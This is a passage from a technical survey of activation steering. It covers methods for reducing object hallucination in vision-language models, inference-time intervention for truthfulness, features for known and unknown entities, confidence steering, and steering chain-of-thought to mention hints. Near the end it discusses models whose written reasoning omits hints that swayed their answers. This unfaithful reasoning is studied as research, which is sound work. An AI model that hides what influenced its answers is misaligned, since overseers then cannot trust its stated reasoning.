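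An image encoder, usually a transformer itself, divides the picture into small squares called patches and computes a vector for each one. A connecting module then converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. In LLaVA-Next, an open model, this module is a two-layer MLP. InstructBLIP, an older model, uses a module called a Q-Former, which condenses the image first. The language model receives a single sequence,

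$$x^{(0)} = (v_1,\dots,v_n,\; e_1,\dots,e_m)$$

where the $v_i$ are image tokens and the $e_j$ are the word tokens of the prompt. Each image token has its own residual stream, and attention carries information from it to the text positions that follow.

The model processes the image once, together with the prompt. Every word it writes then adds another text position for attention to draw on, while the number of image tokens stays the same. As the text grows, the image has less influence on the next word and the model's learned language patterns have more. *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect dilution.

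*REVIS* (Wu, Shi et al., 2026) offers indirect evidence for this. In descriptions limited to 64 tokens, 5.3% of the objects Qwen2.5-VL-32B mentioned were absent from the image, compared with 11.1% when the limit was 512 tokens. But objects that come late in a description are often small or partly hidden, so fading isn't the only possible explanation.

In *Steer Where It Matters*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the image affects each word of an answer. Most words were about as likely without the image as with it, and the few large effects were scattered through the answer. The image therefore seems to matter at particular words, a pattern we would miss if we only described its influence as fading steadily over the answer.

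### Changing what the model describes

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that image content can be steered through the residual stream. The researchers used LLaVA-Next 7B and ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For each of two classes, such as hay and pizza, they averaged the residual stream vectors over all image tokens of many images. They then subtracted one average from the other and added the difference at every image token of a new picture.

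With a vector toward "pizza", the model described a picture of hay bales on a farm as a picnic. The edit changed the subject of the description but kept the outdoor setting. In another case, the model described a photograph of two lions as two people in lion costumes and, with a stronger edit, as two people with backpacks. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for coherence and closeness to the target class, and its scores agreed well with human raters' scores.

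The edits worked best in early and middle layers. To find out why, Rajaram and colleagues set the residual stream to zero at all image tokens from a given layer onward. Starting early ruined the descriptions, but starting after layer 12 hardly affected their coherence. They conclude that the model has moved the image information to the text tokens by then. Coherence is weak evidence for this, because a fluent description can still be wrong, but the declining effect of steering also supports this conclusion. An edit in a late layer should therefore target the text tokens.

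These edits made the model describe things that weren't in the picture, which shows that directions for image content affect the output. But strengthening visual grounding requires a direction that favours whatever the current image contains. Directions taken from words don't provide one. Vectors built from the words for the two classes steered the image tokens no better than random vectors did.

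### Counting objects that aren't there

Object hallucination means mentioning an object that the image doesn't contain. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) measures it in descriptions of photographs from COCO, a dataset with labels for common objects. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

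Lower is better for both, but a model can improve $\text{CHAIR}_S$ by mentioning fewer objects. Suppose each mentioned object has an independent 10% chance of being absent from the image. A caption with five objects contains at least one error 41% of the time, and a caption with three objects 27% of the time. Caption recall, the share of labelled objects that the caption mentions, helps detect this.

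POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" The absent objects come from three sources: a random draw, the most common objects in the dataset, and objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The last group, called adversarial, is the hardest. Half the questions concern objects that are present, so one can work out how often the model says yes to an absent object from two published numbers:

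$$\text{false-yes rate} = 1 + \text{recall} - 2\times\text{accuracy}$$

In POPE, recall is the share of present objects for which the model answers yes. The false-yes rate is POPE's closest measure to a hallucination rate, but papers rarely report it.

### Fixed shifts in the encoder and the language model

Visual and textual intervention (VTI) was an early method of this kind. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, noticed that about 15% of an encoder's features change a lot when mild noise leaves the meaning of the picture intact. Averaging the features over many noisy copies reduced hallucination, while noise alone increased it. Their method imitates the averaging with a fixed vector:

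1. Hide random patches of an example image several times and average the encoder's activations over the copies. Subtract the activations for the intact image.
2. Repeat this for 50 images and keep the main direction the differences share (the first principal component). Add it at every layer and patch of the encoder.
3. Pair a correct caption of each image with a version to which a GPT model has added false details. Subtract the language model's last-token activations for the false caption from those for the correct one, and again keep the main direction.
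4. Add this second direction at every layer of the language model while it writes.

VTI computes both vectors in advance, so it adds almost no running time. Liu and colleagues compared it with two methods that change how the model picks tokens, OPERA and visual contrastive decoding (VCD). VCD resembles context-aware decoding, but it uses a distorted image where context-aware decoding leaves out the passage. VTI raised average POPE accuracy from 79.8% to 86.5% in LLaVA-1.5, from 76.3% to 81.8% in InstructBLIP and from 83.5% to 85.2% in Qwen-VL. It scored higher than OPERA and VCD on all three models.

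Two other teams later found no such gain. In their tests, unsteered LLaVA-1.5 already scored 85% to 86%, close to the steered score in the original paper, and VTI lowered accuracy slightly. VTI did reduce hallucination in captions. When Zhang and colleagues reran it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, $\text{CHAIR}_S$ fell from 46.0% to 35.8% and $\text{CHAIR}_I$ from 12.8% to 11.1%. But caption recall also fell, from 78.9% to 76.8%, whereas the original paper reports that VTI raises it.

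Some of the improvement may come from shorter captions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, found that stronger VTI edits lowered $\text{CHAIR}_S$ and progressively shortened the output. They fed the model the same caption with and without the edit and, at each word, compared the score of the end-of-text token with the highest score among all other tokens. The edit narrowed the gap throughout, so the model was closer to stopping at every step. They were proposing a competing method, MESA, but the test is sound. It shows a bias toward stopping, but not how much of the drop in hallucination that bias explains. Measuring caption length would also miss some changes in the model's writing. Nullu, another method they tested, kept captions as long as before but shifted the model toward rarer words.

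The largest drop in scores occurred on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When Wu and colleagues reran VTI on it, the model's score fell from 70.2 to 56.4 on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions about images, and from 2,328 to 2,084 on MME, which tests perception and reasoning with yes-or-no questions. They may have used too strong an edit for this model, but a fixed shift at every layer is easy to make too strong.

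### Removing the language habit from a visual vector

Wu and colleagues designed Revis to avoid that damage. They start with the obvious contrast, the same correct caption with and without the image:

$$v_{\text{raw}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h(\text{image},\text{true caption}) - h(\text{no image},\text{true caption})\big]$$

The average is over 100 examples, and $h$ is the stream at the caption's final token. Adding this vector worked at low strengths, but performance deteriorated quickly above about 0.5, and near 0.7 the model produced endless repetition or nothing. CHAIR fell to zero at that point because an empty caption contains no false objects.

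Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse to language habits mixed into the visual vector. To capture those habits, they run the model without an image, once with a false caption and once with a refusal such as "I don't see any image here":

$$v_{\text{prior}} = \mathbb{E}\big[h(\text{no image},\text{false caption}) - h(\text{no image},\text{refusal})\big]$$

They then remove the part of the first vector that lies along the second, just as one deletes a signal from the stream:

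$$v_{\text{vis}} = v_{\text{raw}} - \frac{v_{\text{raw}}\cdot v_{\text{prior}}}{\lVert v_{\text{prior}}\rVert^2}\,v_{\text{prior}}$$

The purified vector tolerated much higher strengths, and the researchers chose 1.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Part of that tolerance could arise because removing a component shortens the vector. The paper reports a high cosine similarity between the two vectors in deep layers. If the similarity were 0.9, the purified vector would be 44% as long as the raw one. Unless the code rescales it, adding it at a strength of 1.6 would then be no larger a change than adding the raw vector at 0.7. The language-habit vector also captures more than language habits. A true caption differs from a refusal in many of the same ways as a false one, so the subtraction may remove a general signal for describing rather than refusing.

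Revis edits one late layer, and only when the current state points away from $v_{\text{vis}}$. A gate triggers the edit when the negative cosine similarity between the two exceeds a threshold set on correct answers. Some models need this gate. Without it, LLaVA-1.5 broke off a caption and repeated the word "until" indefinitely. The choice of layer matters just as much. In LLaVA-1.5, moving the edit from layer 30 to layer 31 raised $\text{CHAIR}_I$ from 14% to 48%. The appendix says layer 31 was chosen, but the main results match the row for layer 30, presumably because one count starts at zero. Anyone reproducing Revis should check the layer numbering first.

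In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Revis lowered $\text{CHAIR}_S$ from 31% to 25%, while VCD, M3ID, ONLY, AGLA and VTI ranged from 29% to 35%. The paper's abstract reports this as a 19% reduction compared with state-of-the-art methods, but the 19% is relative to the unsteered model. The test used only 100 images, so the gain amounts to six captions. $\text{CHAIR}_I$ didn't improve (8.1% before, 8.2% after). $\text{CHAIR}_S$ can fall without $\text{CHAIR}_I$ if captions mention fewer objects or if the errors are concentrated in fewer captions. The paper doesn't report caption length or recall, so readers can't tell which happened.

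Revis preserved general ability better than VTI did. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the MM-Vet score rose from 70.2 to 72.2 and the MME score from 2,328 to 2,345. In LLaVA-1.5, the MME score rose but the MM-Vet score fell from 35.9 to 33.5. Generating each token took about 0.025 seconds with or without Revis, compared with roughly 0.05 seconds for VCD.

With Revis, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on POPE rose from 88.2% to 90.0%, but all of the gain came from questions about objects that were present. On adversarial questions, recall rose from 79.9% to 86.4%, while the false-yes rate (how often the model says yes when the object is absent), calculated from the published figures, nearly doubled from 5.7% to 10.8%. Averaged over the three kinds of question, the false-yes rate also rose in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3, barely changed in Qwen3-VL and fell in InternVL3.5. In most of these models, then,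 Revis made the model more likely to say yes, which helps accuracy but is hard to describe as a reduction in hallucination.

### A direction taken from the prompt itself

VTI and Revis use the same vector for every picture. RUDDER, the method of Zou and colleagues, computes a new one for each picture during the pass over the prompt, which the model has to make anyway. At one chosen layer, it records what the attention block adds to the stream at every image and prompt token, averages these updates, and scales the result to length 1. While the model writes, RUDDER adds this vector $v$ to the stream just after the attention block, with a strength that depends on the current state $h_t$:

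$$s_t = \cos(h_t, v), \qquad g_t = \frac{\ln(1+e^{ks_t+c})}{\ln(1+e^{ks_t+c})+\ln(1+e^{-ks_t+c})}$$

$$h_t' = h_t + \mathrm{Attn}(h_t) + \alpha_{\max}\,g_t\,v$$

For LLaVA-1.5, the settings were $k=5$, $c=1$ and $\alpha_{\max}=20$. A similarity of 0 then gives $g_t=0.5$, so the added vector has length 10. Its length is about 15 at a similarity of 0.2 and about 5 at −0.2.

RUDDER pushes hardest where the state is already similar to the vector, whereas Revis pushes only where similarity is low. Zou and colleagues defend RUDDER's design by arguing that low similarity often indicates a grammatical word that doesn't depend on the image, or an unstable state that a strong push could disrupt. The drawback is that RUDDER intervenes least at some of the errors it should correct. In one of their examples, the words for a remote control that isn't in the image had low similarity and received a weaker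 push.

A study of LLaVA-1.5 led to the choice of a per-image vector. The updates that attention adds to the residual stream grow with depth and are largest at about layers 26 to 32, but their directions no longer align after about layer 21. The large updates suggest that late layers have the most influence on the output, but the scattered directions make it unlikely that one fixed vector fits them all. Taking the vector from the current image is a reasonable response, although the vector stays the same for the whole caption and only its strength adapts. The best layer to edit also depends on the model. A sweep selected layer 30 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 28 in Idefics2, but layer 1 in InstructBLIP.

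The vector averages over the prompt's words as well as the image, so it isn't purely visual. Removing the image rotated it by about 40 degrees, which leaves a cosine similarity of 0.76 between the two versions. Revis would remove much of that shared part. The steering direction is the vector with the image, so the further support that Zou and colleagues report, that this vector is closer to the steering direction than the vector without the image by 0.239 on average, is just 1 minus the 0.76 similarity.

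With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token, RUDDER lowered $\text{CHAIR}_S$ in all five models, including from 46.6% to 28.4% in Idefics2 and from 39.2% to 27.1% in InstructBLIP. Its score of 39.5% in LLaVA-1.5-7B was slightly worse than that of VISTA, another steering method (38.6%), and much worse than that of DeGF (34.2%), a decoding method that takes more than three times as long as RUDDER. POPE accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. The MME score rose in Idefics2 and InstructBLIP but fell from 1,746 to 1,724 in LLaVA-1.5. RUDDER generated text at 96% of normal speed, compared with 58% for VISTA.

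Zou and colleagues also guarded against cautious captions. When they chose edit strengths on 100 held-out images, they rejected any setting that kept less than 95% of the original caption recall. This limit was needed because stronger edits lowered recall. It still allows a loss of up to 5%, and the main results don't include each method's recall.

### Steering at the words that need the image

Token-level visual-sensitivity steering (TLVS), from Zhang, Li and their co-authors, starts from the finding that the image matters at only a few words. The model first writes an answer $\hat y$ while it can see the image. The researchers then feed this answer back with and without the image $I$, and compare the log-probability of each token:

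$$\Delta_t = \log p(\hat y_t \mid x, I, \hat y_{<t}) - \log p(\hat y_t \mid x, \varnothing, \hat y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat y_{<t}$ is the answer before token $t$, and $\varnothing$ marks the missing image. If the image raises a token's probability from 5% to 50%, $\Delta_t$ is 2.3. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, that value was the cut-off for the top 5% of tokens.

The rest of the method has three steps:

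1. Within each example, average the normalized activations of the 5% of tokens with the largest $|\Delta_t|$ and subtract the average for the 5% with the smallest. The main direction of these differences over all examples is the starting vector for each layer.
2. Train the vectors, but not the model, on answers in which people have corrected hallucinated details. Two penalties keep the vectors near their starting values and the output near the original.
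3. While writing, run the model with and without the image at each step. The more the two predictions differ, the stronger the edit. It applies to every layer except the first and last.

The first step sorts tokens by the size of $\Delta_t$ and ignores its sign, so it groups words that the image makes more likely with words that it makes less likely. Words that depend on the image are also mostly nouns and adjectives, while the others include many articles and prepositions, so the starting vector may partly encode a word's part of speech. The training in the second step could correct this. In LLaVA-1.5, the starting vector raised average POPE accuracy by 1.7 points, training added 1.9, and the adaptive strength added another 1.1.

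Adaptive strength helped more with captions. On AMBER, which also measures how much of the image a description covers, applying the trained vectors at a fixed strength lowered LLaVA-1.5's coverage from 50.3% to 44.5%. With adaptive strength, coverage rose to 51.8% and hallucination fell further.

On COCO captions, TLVS had lower CHAIR scores in LLaVA-1.5 than every method it was compared with, including VCD, VTI, VISTA and preference training on the same kind of human corrections. Caption recall rose from 78.9% to 82.2%. The timing data also suggest that captions kept their length. An unsteered caption took 3.34 seconds at 31.25 milliseconds per token, or about 107 tokens, and a steered one took 6.79 seconds at 64.01 milliseconds per token, or about 106. Of the four methods, TLVS is the clearest case of reducing false objects without making captions shorter or emptier. Steering doubled the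 running time, however, and the paper reports no general-ability test such as MME or MM-Vet.

### Captions compared with yes-or-no questions

The table gives each measure in percent before and after steering. POPE accuracy is the average over the three kinds of question.

| Model | Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Caption recall | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VTI (TLVS team's run) | 46.0 → 35.8 | 12.8 → 11.1 | 78.9 → 76.8 | 85.1 → 84.8 |
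| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VTI (Revis team's run) | 54.0 → 35.0 | 15.8 → 15.6 | – | 85.6 → 84.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Revis | 54.0 → 30.0 | 15.8 → 14.2 | – | 85.6 → 86.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | RUDDER | 48.6 → 39.5 | 13.6 → 10.5 | – | 85.3 → 86.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TLVS | 46.0 → 31.2 | 12.8 → 9.7 | 78.9 → 82.2 | 85.1 → 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VTI (Revis team's run) | 31.0 → 35.0 | 8.1 → 7.5 | – | 88.2 → 87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Revis | 31.0 → 25.0 | 8.1 → 8.2 | – | 88.2 → 90.0 |
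| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RUDDER | 35.2 → 26.9 | 9.5 → 7.0 | – | 88.8 → 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | TLVS | 24.0 → 12.0 | 7.0 → 5.2 | 86.7 → 83.9 | 86.9 → 87.3 |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the methods, because the unsteered Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a $\text{CHAIR}_S$ of 24%, 31% or 35% depending on the paper, a spread as large as most of the gains.

Within each paper, steering generally helps captions far more than yes-or-no answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TLVS halved the share of captions with a false object but added only 0.4 points on POPE, a yes-or-no test. TLVS in LLaVA-1.5 is an exception, with large gains on both tests. A POPE answer is a single word straight after the prompt, so no earlier output can dilute the image's influence. A model can also leave an object it is unsure about out of a caption, but it can't skip a yes-or-no question. If the edits mainly improved how well the model recognizes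 objects, POPE should have risen more. For most of these methods, the pattern suggests that steering mainly changes which objects the model mentions.

TLVS lowered recall by 2.8 points in the newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so it removed mentions of some real objects along with the false ones. Preference training reached a similar $\text{CHAIR}_S$ of 13.4%, but recall fell to 62.7%, a loss that CHAIR alone would not show.

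## Steering toward what the model already knows

When a prompt contains no document or image, the model has only its parametric knowledge to draw on, and its answers can go wrong in two ways. It may have stored the right answer but give a popular wrong one, such as that medieval scholars thought the Earth was flat. Or it may have stored nothing and make something up. A steering vector can't supply a missing fact, because the same vector serves every question. It can help only if the residual stream already carries information that the output doesn't reflect, such as which answer is true or whether the model has an answer at all. (Steering toward memory in a knowledge conflict is an easier task, since much of the effect there comes from weakening the passage.)

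### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to show in *Inference-Time Intervention* that a model knows more than its answers suggest. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a false belief. Each question comes with several true and false answers. Their best probe on LLaMA-7B, an early open model, distinguished true answers from false ones with 83.3% accuracy, while only 31.6% of the model's own answers were true.

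This gap probably overstates the hidden knowledge. Judging a given answer is easier than producing one, and a probe that always guessed "false" would score about 56%. The researchers also report splitting the data by answer rather than by question, so a probe could train on some answers to a question and be validated on others.

They built the edit in four steps:

1. Train a separate probe on the output of each attention head at the last token of a question and its answer.
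2. Keep the 48 heads (of 1,024) whose probes are most accurate.
3. For each of these heads, take the difference in means between true and false answers and scale it to length 1. Call this $\theta_h$, and let $\sigma_h$ be the standard deviation of the head's activations along it.
4. While the model writes, add $\alpha\sigma_h\theta_h$ to the head's output at every token.

If $Q_h$ is the matrix that carries a head's output into the residual stream, the total edit at one layer is

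$$v = \alpha\sum_h \sigma_h Q_h\theta_h$$

This vector is the same for every prompt, so one can store it in the model's bias terms, making the edit a permanent change to the weights. The chosen strength, $\alpha=15$, shifts each selected head's output by 15 standard deviations, far outside its usual range.

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a true answer, so the main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions.

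| Model | Method | True (%) | True × informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | Fine-tuning | 47.1 | 36.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | Worked examples in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | Steering | 49.1 | 43.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | Steering + worked examples | 53.5 | 51.4 |
| Alpaca | None | 32.7 | 32.5 |
| Alpaca | Steering | 66.6 | 65.1 |
| Vicuna | None | 55.6 | 51.5 |
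| Vicuna | Steering | 88.6 | 74.0 |

Steering doubled Alpaca's score. In LLaMA-7B, however, it did worse than putting worked examples in the prompt, and combining the two scored only 1.9 points higher than the examples alone. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the share of informative answers. This share hardly changed in Alpaca but fell from about 93% to 84% in Vicuna, so some of Vicuna's extra truthfulness came from declining to answer. Vicuna's loss on ordinary web text also rose from 2.63 to 3.36, roughly doubling its perplexity.

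For knowledge grounding, a model should decline to answer when it hasn't stored the answer, and only then. The TruthfulQA score penalizes all uninformative answers equally, so it can't distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Li and colleagues found that stronger edits produced more replies of "I have no comment" and advise users to choose the edit strength based on how much they value caution.

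TheSIZE of the gain depended on the direction used. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, the difference in means raised the main score from 30.5% to 42.3%, the probe's weight vector to 34.8%, and a random direction to 31.2%.

Li and colleagues stress that TruthfulQA tests only whether a model avoids common misconceptions. A vector that simply made the model distrust popular claims could therefore also raise its score. To test for broader effects, they applied the same edit to other datasets without refitting it. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the model had to rank the true answer above a plausible false one written by GPT-4. Its accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. The edit did not reduce accuracy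 on these tests, but the results offer little evidence of a general truth direction.

### Building the vector from influential tokens

A difference in means picks up anything that separates true answers from false ones. The method in Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, called GrAInS, tries to narrow the vector down to the input tokens that most affect which answer the model prefers. For an input $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the preference is

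$$f(x) = \log P(y^+\mid x) - \log P(y^-\mid x)$$

The researchers use integrated gradients to divide this preference among the tokens. An ordinary gradient measures how much $f$ changes when a token's embedding changes slightly, but it can be near zero for an important token if the model is already confident. Integrated gradients starts from neutral embeddings, moves them toward the real ones in steps (five in the text experiments), and adds up each token's effect along the way. A positive total means the token favours the preferred answer.

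GrAInS then masks the three tokens with the highest totals, $I^+$, and separately the three with the lowest, $I^-$. At each layer it records how the last token's activation changes:

$$\delta^+ = h(x)-h(x\setminus I^+), \qquad \delta^- = h(x)-h(x\setminus I^-)$$

The first principal component of each difference over 50 examples gives $v^+$ and $v^-$, and the steering vector is $v^+-v^-$. GrAInS adds a multiple of this vector at every layer and token, then rescales each activation to its original length. Anyone reproducing this should first check the signs of $v^+$ and $v^-$, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and reversing one of them would turn the subtraction into an addition.

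On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, GrAInS raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 34.15% to 47.37%. Masking randomly chosen tokens raised it to 38.47%, about a third of the gain, so most of the improvement depends on choosing the right tokens. GrAInS also raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 51.4% to 59.9%.

Contrastive activation addition reached 44.6% in Llama and 56.7% in Qwen, about 3 points below GrAInS in each model. With at most 817 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points. When the models wrote their own answers, the advantage of GrAInS in Llama was only 1.4 points. The share of answers worded more like a true reference answer than a false one rose from 38.2% to 47.9% with GrAInS and to 46.5% with contrastive activation addition.

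The two methods differed far more on MMLU, where GrAInS left Llama's accuracy almost unchanged at 69.2% and contrastive activation addition cut it from 69.3% to 51.5%. A loss that large suggests the researchers used too strong an edit for the older method. Comparing the methods at strengths that lower MMLU accuracy equally would show more clearly how much the choice of tokens helps.

### Features for known and unknown entities

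TruthfulQA is a poor test of whether a model can recognize that it has no answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of this recognition in Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and left out the rest.

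They then ran the stream at the last token of each name through an SAE and scored every feature by

$$s_{\text{known}} = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the share of names on which the feature is active. For unknown entities they reversed the subtraction. To avoid a feature that recognizes only athletes, say, they picked the one whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest. One feature is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another is active on the invented player "Wilson Brown", on "20 Angry Men" and on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The clearest features appeared in middle layers, from about layer 9 in Gemma 2 2B.

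The SAEs were trained on the base model, but their features also affected refusals in the chat model, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on 100 questions about unknown entities, using ten random features at the same layer and strength as controls. Adding the unknown-entity direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question. Removing that direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity direction reduced them slightly, and in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown when the unsteered model had refused to answer. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

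These edits were about twice the length of the stream vector, so normalization probably weakened much of the other information in the stream.

The features seem to work by changing what later attention heads copy. Some heads copy facts from the position of an entity's name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to names the model knows. Adding the unknown-entity direction at the name reduces that attention, even for a famous person, while adding the known-entity direction increases it. Extra attention to an invented name can't retrieve facts the model doesn't have, which may be why steering with the known-entity direction leads the model to make facts up.

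Neither edit by itself improves knowledge grounding. The unknown-entity direction also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player, and the known-entity direction makes the model more likely to answer when it shouldn't. Both change how readily the model answers without improving how well it distinguishes known from unknown entities. Multiplying the unknown-entity feature's activation might work better, because this would have no effect on names where the feature is inactive. A proper test would report refusals for both known and unknown entities.

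A model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for features that predict errors on questions the chat model does answer. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model, they found one at the marker that opens the model's turn. Given one wrong answer and one right one, the feature identified the wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too inaccurate for the feature alone to determine when the model should decline to answer. The feature is also active on text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

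### How context moves a truth direction

The TruthfulQA vectors come from questions without a document, but people may use the steered model with retrieved text. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied how adding a passage changes the direction that separates true from false answers. For each statement they wrote four prompts, telling the model to support or refute the statement, with and without a passage. In each condition they subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one, which gives $v_c$ with context and $v_{nc}$ without it. The angle $\theta$ between them satisfies

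$$\cos\theta = \frac{v_c\cdot v_{nc}}{\lVert v_c\rVert\,\lVert v_{nc}\rVert}$$

In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and pointed in much more similar directions in middle layers, but they never aligned fully. They were closest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. In later layers the angle either levelled off or grew again. Passages that contradicted the model's stored knowledge produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. In Llama's last layer, contradicting passages rotated the vector 13 to 22 degrees more than various kinds of random or unrelated text did.

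A truth vector fitted on bare questions may have less effect when the prompt includes a document, especially one that contradicts the model's memory, because the useful direction may change. If the added vector has length $m$ and lies at an angle $\theta$ to the useful direction with context, its component in that direction has length $m\cos\theta$. That is 87% of $m$ at 30 degrees, half at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. The remaining component, of length $m\sin\theta$, is perpendicular to the useful direction.

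This is an inference from the geometry. Adarsh and colleagues steered the models with and without context, but they appear to have fitted a separate vector for each condition, so the experiment doesn't show how well a vector fitted in one condition works in the other. In most settings, the edits reversed the true or false label of nearly every output. Qwen3-4B was the exception, with rates from 11% to 100%.

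The angle also doesn't depend on whether a statement is true, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" would reverse both of the statement's vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. It therefore measures how a passage changes the difference between supporting and refuting the statement. A more direct test would average the truth vectors over many statements in each condition, compare the two averages, and try both on prompts that contain documents. Until someone has done that for a given model, it is safer to fit the vector on prompts like those it will be used with.

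### Matching stated confidence to accuracy

A model's activations may also encode a good estimate of its accuracy that differs from the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar sampled 50 answers to each question to measure how often the model was right. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe at layer 21 predicted this accuracy with a correlation of 0.80, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked. The two probes' weight vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer, and sets of ten directions for each property overlapped only slightly more than random sets did.

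The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar compared difference-in-means vectors for accuracy and stated confidence. The vectors' cosine similarity rose to 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They attribute this to reasoning interfering with the confidence signal. But their published prompt has the model give its rating before it writes any reasoning, so the wording of the prompt might explain the change instead. Steering confidence in the combined prompt also made the model's answers less accurate. Miao and Ungar avoid this by asking for the confidence rating in a separate run and steering only that run.

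The confidence vector also worked on data it wasn't built from, but better in some models than in others. A vector built from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on MMLU from 18.7% to between 3.6% and 76.2%, depending on the steering strength. In Qwen2.5-7B, the range was only 58.3% to 68.8%.

The large calibration gains from choosing a strength for each question come only from MATH, and they may be due more to the probe than to the edit. The probe already supplies the accuracy estimate, and the method then generates 50 steered replies per question to get the model to state it. A developer could show the user the probe's estimate directly, but the main comparison doesn't include that baseline, so it's unclear whether having the model state the estimate adds anything. The steering also doesn't change the answers, so it can warn a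 user about a wrong answer but not correct it.

### Acknowledging a hint

A model's written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced its answer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) added hints toward wrong options in multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor preferred one of them. The researchers subtracted the mean activations for responses that didn't mention the hint from the mean for responses that did. They scaled the resulting vector to length 5 and added it at every generated token.

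The table gives percentages before and after steering. The last column is the share of answers choosing the hinted option that never mention the hint. The MMLU row uses only the professor hint, while the rows for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, combine four kinds of hint.

| Model and test | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned the hint | Chose it without mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
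| Gemma-3 12B, MMLU | 32 → 35 | 62 → 89 | 31 → 5 |
| Gemma-3 12B, GPQA | 71 → 70 | 47 → 54 | 48 → 42 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B, GPQA | 41 → 41 | 47 → 48 | 46 → 41 |
| Gemma-3 4B, GPQA | 63 → 64 | 52 → 51 | 39 → 40 |

Steering worked reliably only in Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models, and it worked best on MMLU. With steering, the model followed the hint about as often as before but mentioned it much more often. In that model, a vector built from one kind of hint worked about as well on the other kinds.

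Nguyen and colleagues point out that mentioning a hint doesn't prove the hint influenced the answer. Judging from their MMLU figures, the share of answers mentioning the hint also rose among those that did not choose the hinted option, from about 59% to 86%. A model can honestly mention a hint and reject it, but this pattern suggests that the vector encourages the model to discuss the hint whether or not it mattered. Another of their vectors, optimized to make the model resolve to consider the hints in the problem, worked about as well as the difference in means, which fits this reading.

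The failure in the smaller models is weak evidence that this kind of steering needs a large model. The researchers tested only three models, from two families, and used the same absolute strength at layers ranging from 3 to 41, although the residual stream's norm can differ greatly between layers. They chose those layers with probes that fitted the training data perfectly but did only modestly better than chance on GPQA. Only gpt-5-nano judged whether each response mentioned the hint, and the researchers did not check its labels against human ones. A search over layers and relative strengths in each model would show whether the smaller models lack a usable direction or were just steered at the wrong layer or strength.

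## Testing whether the direction caused the change

A steered model can score higher for reasons unrelated to the concept its vector is named after. The researchers may have chosen a layer and strength that scored well by chance, or any change of that size to the residual stream might have raised the score. The vector may also work through something it shares with a related concept, as the vector for acknowledging hints may have done. Each explanation needs a different comparison to rule it out, and some vectors pass the easier comparisons but fail the harder ones.

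### New data and a good prompt

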